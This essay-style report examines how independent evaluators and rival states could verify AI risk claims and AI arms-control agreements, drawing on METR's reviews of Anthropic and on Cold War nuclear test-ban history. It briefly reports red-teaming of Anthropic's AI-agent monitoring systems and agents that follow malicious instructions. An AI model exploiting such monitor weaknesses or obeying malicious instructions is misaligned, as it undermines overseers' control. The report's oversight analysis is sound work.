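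METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anyone who heard only that METR agreed about the risk would have missed this.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that one of its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the evidence Anthropic presented was inadequate to establish this. For example, Anthropic had summarised a staff survey in a way that counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. If METR had reported only a "pass", the verdict would have been correct, but readers would not have learned that Anthropic's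 evidence was inadequate or that METR had relied on other evidence.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but as far as possible shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a general verdict, nobody can tell which of them are good, and companies can choose friendly ones. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

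A simple calculation shows how much depends on trust. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is within some limit, and that an honest assessor gets the answer right 95% of the time. A pass then raises the probability to 95%. Now suppose the reader also sees a 30% chance that the assessor would report a pass whatever it found. A pass would come in 96.5% of cases if the developer complied and 33.5% if it didn't, so the probability rises only to

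0.965/(0.965 + 0.335) ≈ 74%

Published evidence can reduce the reader's 30%. Without it, the reader has to rely on the assessor's record, funding and possible conflicts of interest. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR reached any conclusion about it. And METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR's *Updates* mention commitments of around $71 million raised in six months, so it could lose a company's goodwill and remain financially secure, but it can't do this kind of work without access.

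Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report. Congress could then check METR's verdict independently. A foreign government still couldn't, and it might worry about who else was reading the evidence.

Thieves also have reason to target assessors. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, as METR (2026) disclosed that August. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a spy who broke into such an assessor might learn about several companies at once.

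### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the evaluators to report incidents, check whether companies keep their safety commitments, and examine both the finished models and how companies train them. He sees the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and gives the example of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

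春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, workspace and almost the same access as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier, stricter agreement that let Anthropic block the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. Still, when a company can block publication, outsiders who see no review can't tell whether the evaluators found something bad or never finished.

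People inside a company can discover things that a reader of its documents can't. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, whose results METR published in October, also found some.

METR's position is weaker than a bank supervisor's. The supervisor works for a government that can compel the bank to answer and punish it if it doesn't, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Even supervisors with legal powers can grow too close to the people they watch. In 2009, the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, at its request, and found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

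Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard of independence that excludes evaluators who own shares in the company. Besides METR, it names SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic, so sceptics may wonder how freely it would criticise the company.

### Government testers

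Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. Their staff can hold security clearances, so they can use secret information about cyberattacks or biological weapons that a company couldn't see. In late 2024, the two bodies jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the developers' consent. The close alliance between the two countries made this cooperation easier.

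In 2025 CAISI also tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation because the company publishes its models' weights. CAISI found the models less capable than leading American ones, and agents built on one of them were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

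CAISI's measurements may well be right, and others can repeat much of the work because the weights are public. But CAISI belongs to the department responsible for promoting American business, so China has little reason to take its verdicts on trust. This type of testing also can't cover the models that would matter most to a treaty, since a state wouldn't publish the weights of its best cyber weapon.

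### What changes between rival states

A company and its assessor are normally subject to the same laws and can take disputes to court. Two rival states have no such common authority, and each can put pressure on the assessor.

B's government would have a stake in any assessment of B's developers, because it may use their models in its armed forces and would gain if they passed. It could classify inconvenient records, threaten an assessor's relatives or order a developer to show a weaker model. A therefore couldn't treat B's national AI institute as a third party, however good its scientists were. Nor would a non-profit from A count as a third party to B, which would expect A's intelligence services to question the staff when they got home.

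Security clearances make this worse. B would want to investigate anyone before they saw its most secret models, and would probably insist on a lasting duty of secrecy. But the more B knows about an assessor and the more power it has over them, the less A can rely on what they report.

Choosing people by nationality is also imprecise. In 2023 Iran barred several experienced IAEA inspectors. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of its core group there. If B had the right to bar inspectors this way, it could keep out spies or the people best at finding hidden models, and A couldn't easily tell which it was doing.

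Employing assessors through a neutral organization would not guarantee their neutrality either. UN staff must not take instructions from any government, but Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet citizen and one of the UN's most senior officials, secretly passed information to the CIA for more than two years before he defected in 1978. Intelligence agencies would have even more reason to recruit an assessor who knew the weak points of both sides' AI models.

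The two states could organise the assessment in at least three ways.

| | Neutral body | Paired national teams | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sees the secrets?** | Staff from other countries | Experts from both rivals | Mostly equipment that both rivals designed |
| **Why might A believe a pass?** | The body's reputation | A's own people saw the evidence | A's own people helped to build and run the test |
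| **What does B risk?** | A recruits or hacks the staff | A's experts learn B's methods directly | The equipment has a flaw, or staff learn from the results |
| **Closest precedent** | IAEA and OPCW | Argentina and Brazil | Britain and Norway's work on warheads |

A neutral body would need people who can draw out an advanced model's full capabilities, and many of them have worked for American or Chinese companies. The two sides can also disagree about who is neutral. After the Korean War, Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia supervised the ban on bringing in additional weapons. The American-led command regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak members as agents of the other side who obstructed inspections in the North. In 1956 it expelled the inspection teams from the South.

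Argentina and Brazil set up a joint nuclear inspectorate in 1991, in which each country's experts inspect the other's plants. It has lasted for decades and built a lot of trust. But both countries had already given up competing for a bomb, and the arrangement loses the main benefit of a third party because the neighbour's experts see the plants themselves. If two states still racing to build better AI inspected each other this way, they would face the transparency–security trade-off in full again.

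A joint laboratory reduces this problem by letting both sides know everything about the test and as little as possible about the model. British and Norwegian scientists used this approach from 2007 to develop an information barrier. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain couldn't show it a real warhead, but the Norwegians could know everything about the instrument. An AI laboratory could use confidential computing in the same way for tests that a program can score. But assessors who have to read a model's answers to decide what to try next will learn what it can do.

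Paired teams and joint laboratories also need a rule for disagreements. Suppose each state's experts independently would wrongly fail a compliant model 5% of the time and miss a real violation 20% of the time. If either side alone can declare a violation, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or about 10%, and the chance of missing a violation is 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 4%. If both must agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or 0.25%, but the chance of missing a violation rises to 1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 36%.

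These figures assume that the experts are honest and make their mistakes independently. In practice B's experts would hardly ever vote to fail B's own model, so a rule that both sides must agree to fail a model would clear almost every model. If one side's vote were enough, A's experts could fail any model they liked. The two states could add a neutral member to break ties, but that person would then decide every contested case, and both intelligence services would have reason to recruit them.

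## How much certainty would governments demand?

Engineers can estimate how often a sensor or test will give a false alarm and how often it will miss a violation, but governments have to decide which errors they will accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in the early 1960s, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on whether inspectors could visit three times a year or seven.

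### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). But seismologists couldn't always tell an explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious events. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to cover a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory.

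The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three inspections a year were enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviets offered three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961. Khrushchev again offered two or three in December 1962, apparently after a misunderstanding. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed the number with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviets thought Dean had said two to four, but Dean insisted that the figure was eight to ten.

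Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that even eight to ten inspections was substantially fewer than the twelve to twenty the United States had demanded earlier. He also offered precautions to keep inspectors from spying on their way to a site. Envoys met ten times that January without agreeing. In February the United States lowered its demand to seven, and the Soviet Union stayed at two or three.

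The US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected about 60 suspicious events a year. The table uses this figure to show how much the extra inspections would have helped, assuming that inspectors pick events at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site.

| Inspections among 60 events | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
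|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 43% |
| 7 | 12% | 74% |
| 20 | 33% | 99% |

Real inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they could find the right spot and reach a conclusion.

Statistics can't show which row is good enough. McNamara thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough, because he believed the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one. Kennedy was willing to consider five. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith complained that government statisticians were playing down the need for thorough detection by citing a probability that seemed acceptable "to them". Smith used the same kind of reasoning to conclude that the proposed system was unsound.

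Better seismology could have closed the gap. In the US State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, expects 40 to 50 unidentified events a year and thinks analysts could eliminate perhaps half of them. Three inspections among 25 events have a 12% chance of catching a single test, the same as seven among 60. But in July, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. In August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

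### Adequate, effective or foolproof

*Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher, 2019) traces how American governments have also changed their minds about how much verification is enough. In the first decade of the Cold War, some officials demanded "foolproof" verification. The scholars who shaped the treaties of the 1970s settled for "adequate" verification, which could deter or detect militarily significant violations in time to prevent harm. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, a much stricter standard, because it believed that even low-level cheating could help the Soviets. Its officials viewed the Soviet Union differently from their predecessors, although American satellites were no worse in 1981 than in 1979.

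The standard can also reasonably depend on who might cheat. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, which discusses a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, gives the example of China when it had perhaps 200 to 300 weapons. Secret material for another 30 weapons wouldn't have entirely upset the strategic balance, but material for even one or two would be alarming in a country that had none.

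In the test-ban debate, both supporters and opponents used technical uncertainty to make their case. A bomb produces a weaker seismic signal if it explodes in a large enough underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical hiding a test this way was, since it depended on the geology, the construction work and whether the cavity would contain the explosion. Daley, drawing on Gallagher's history, describes how opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject a ban. Supporters emphasised how hard cheating would be and what a state would lose if it got caught. Some also treated a bargaining position as evidence. An article in The Harvard Crimson argued that by asking for only seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few.

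Gallagher thinks supporters of treaties often hurt their own cause by presenting them as purely technical questions, which made it easier for opponents to hide political motives behind technical claims that nobody could disprove. In 1999, the public debate over American ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was about undetected foreign tests and the reliability of old warheads. But according to Gallagher, some opponents privately wanted the United States to be free to test again, and some Republicans would have supported the same treaty from a Republican president. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, quotes a similar analysis of the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Many of the officials who made this claim opposed any such ban.

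Critics with political motives can still be right about seismology, and Gallagher herself advocates cooperative agreements. A useful test is to ask critics what evidence would change their minds. The answers can separate those who are arguing about verification and would accept, say, ten inspections from those who would reject any number and probably don't want the treaty.

### Does doubt feed on itself?

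Daley argues that an AI agreement could get caught in a loop:

1. A state fears that inspectors will spy, so it limits their access.
2. Limited access leaves the other side in doubt about compliance.
3. Domestic opponents use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

AI could speed this up, because software that is better at finding violations is also better at extracting secrets from the same data. A state would also have to worry about what a rival could learn from old records with future software.

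The history of the test ban supports parts of this. Fear of spying clearly limited access. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was in a relatively weak position. But within three years the Soviet offer went from three inspections to none, back to two or three, and then to none again. Soviet secrets can't have changed that much, so diplomacy and tactics must have mattered too.

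Limited access leaves doubt, but information from outside can reduce it. The United States lowered its demand from 20 inspections to seven partly because seismology was improving, and a distant seismometer reveals little except the explosion. Daley expects a worse trade-off between verification and secrecy with AI. This seems right for detailed records of what chips have done, but less so for satellite images of data centres, which a rival can collect without permission.

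The weakest step in the argument is that doubt leads governments to demand a higher standard of proof. Conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad verification system, yet the Kennedy administration kept lowering its demands. Doubt raises the standard only if those who want more proof can block the agreement. In the United States they often can, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A less formal agreement would avoid the vote, but a later president could abandon it more easily.

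A higher standard of certainty does not always lead to more access for inspectors. The Joint Chiefs accepted the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty on conditions that included better national monitoring. Governments can also narrow the agreement, as they did in 1963 by leaving out underground tests. Or they can reduce their demands when they realise that inspectors will visit them too, as the Americans did in 1987. Daley's loop is a real danger, but governments have escaped it before, sometimes by settling for a weaker agreement.

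### Filters and joint experiments

Daley's main technical remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment would separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. The device that blocked unrelated signals on the cables at nuclear tests did something similar. For AI, Daley cites work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined tasks, but he regards the idea that filtering would work against a hostile state as conjecture. A filter also can't stop an intelligence agency from combining a bare "yes" with satellite images and a company's job advertisements. Nor would it satisfy domestic opponents who want more proof.

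Before negotiators take fixed positions, government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists would jointly test what each monitoring system can detect, what information it leaks and how fast it gives a warning. They would agree beforehand on which ways of cheating to test, which would make it harder for opponents of a deal to invent a new technical objection whenever agreement seemed close.

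Daley's precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international group of seismologists that began work in Geneva in 1976. The group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the CTBT's verification system. It ran large international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and the treaty opened for signature in 1996. The resulting network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the explosion was very small.

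The group carried on even when nuclear arms talks were deadlocked in 1983, which shows that rivals can do useful technical work without a political agreement. It helped that the seismologists could test their network on earthquakes, which happen every day and aren't secret, without exposing anyone's weapons. AI researchers could do much the same with openly published models.

The timescale is a bigger problem, because a method for monitoring AI chips might be out of date in two years, while the rock under a test site hardly changes in twenty. Daley therefore wants short cycles of testing and revision, but working quickly is also risky. The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 finished their report in one summer. New American data then seemed to show that they had greatly underestimated how hard it was to tell explosions from earthquakes. Burr and Montford say this conclusion was mistaken,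 but it made the negotiations harder at the time.

Even after twenty years of joint work, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and the treaty has never entered into force. Joint testing can establish how well a sensor works, but Gallagher's *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) found that states agree on verification when the key players want an accord and think that checking it won't cost too much.

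### Scoring 31 agreements

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, examines whether states verify arms control agreements more strictly when the weapons are more dangerous. It scores the intensity of verification in 31 agreements from an Uppsala University database on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
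| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions, such as biological weapons. Wan and colleagues think politics explains these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other. Mutual demands don't explain the Iran deal's high score, because Iran accepted inspections without gaining any right to inspect the other parties.

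The scores also depend on subjective weights. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, while automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's whole life cycle each have 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions on national technical means have lower weights because Wan and colleagues consider them less directly related to checking weapons. Giving more weight to the inspectors' independence would change the ranking, and an online tool lets users try this. The project came out of a two-day event in April 2026, so the scores are rougher than their two decimal places suggest. A high score also doesn't mean that verification succeeded. The INF Treaty came third, but it collapsed in a dispute that its inspections couldn't resolve.

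For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements and checks triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data.

### A warning or a cap?

In late 2026, governments were mostly discussing how to warn each other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Neither plan, as announced, would cap what a model can do.

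Some researchers are preparing for stricter agreements. In November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that the other side can check, and treat human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of the computing infrastructure as complementary. They say the methods vary in maturity and want both countries to develop them in ways that each can trust. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

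Company leaders also want limits, but they have reservations about China. In September, Amodei proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would place evaluators inside companies and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still wants the United States to restrict exports to China while the two countries work together on safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

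The leading state may see little reason to disclose anything. Daley accepts that if a large lead in AI is lasting and decisive, the leader has no incentive to join even a warning agreement. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should mainly avoid squandering it.

Suppose a state thinks it has an 80% chance of reaching the next dangerous capability before its rival. Under a warning agreement, it would probably give the warning instead of receiving one. If giving a warning costs C and receiving one is worth V, joining pays only if

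0.2V > 0.8C

so V has to be more than four times C. For two evenly matched states, V only has to be greater than C. The leader could still benefit if a surprised rival might do something dangerous, because giving a warning would then cost it less or even help it. Daley thinks a warning agreement is most plausible when neither side is sure that a lead would last.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need confidence that the other was also restrained, and how much it would need depends on the type of agreement.

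An incident hotline needs hardly any verification, because each side decides what to report and gives up very little. An agreement to declare large training runs in advance needs more, but it can tolerate a lot of error. If monitoring has a 60% chance of revealing a rival's undeclared run, and a state's own intelligence would have had a 30% chance, the agreement doubles the state's chance of a warning. If monitoring misses a run, the state loses some notice, but it has been free to develop its own models all along. Speed matters more than near-certainty for this kind of agreement, because a report is too late if it arrives after the rival has trained and copied the model.

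Under a cap on AI capability, a state gives up models it could have built, so a rival that cheats undetected can get ahead. A bigger advantage from cheating calls for a higher chance of detection. In 1963, the United States could consider accepting a 12% chance of catching a single secret test because a new weapon usually took several tests, and seven inspections had a 74% chance of catching at least one of ten tests. An AI developer may need only one successful training run and can then copy the model almost for free. Verification of an AI cap would therefore need a high chance of catching the first violation, preferably before the model is finished.

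Verification of a cap would also need to produce fewer false alarms than a warning system. When a warning system gives a false alarm, officials can ask for an explanation and carry on. After a false alarm under a cap, the accusing state might resume building forbidden models, and its rival would probably follow. The parties could make this less likely by agreeing in advance that a failed test leads first to a second test and closer inspection.
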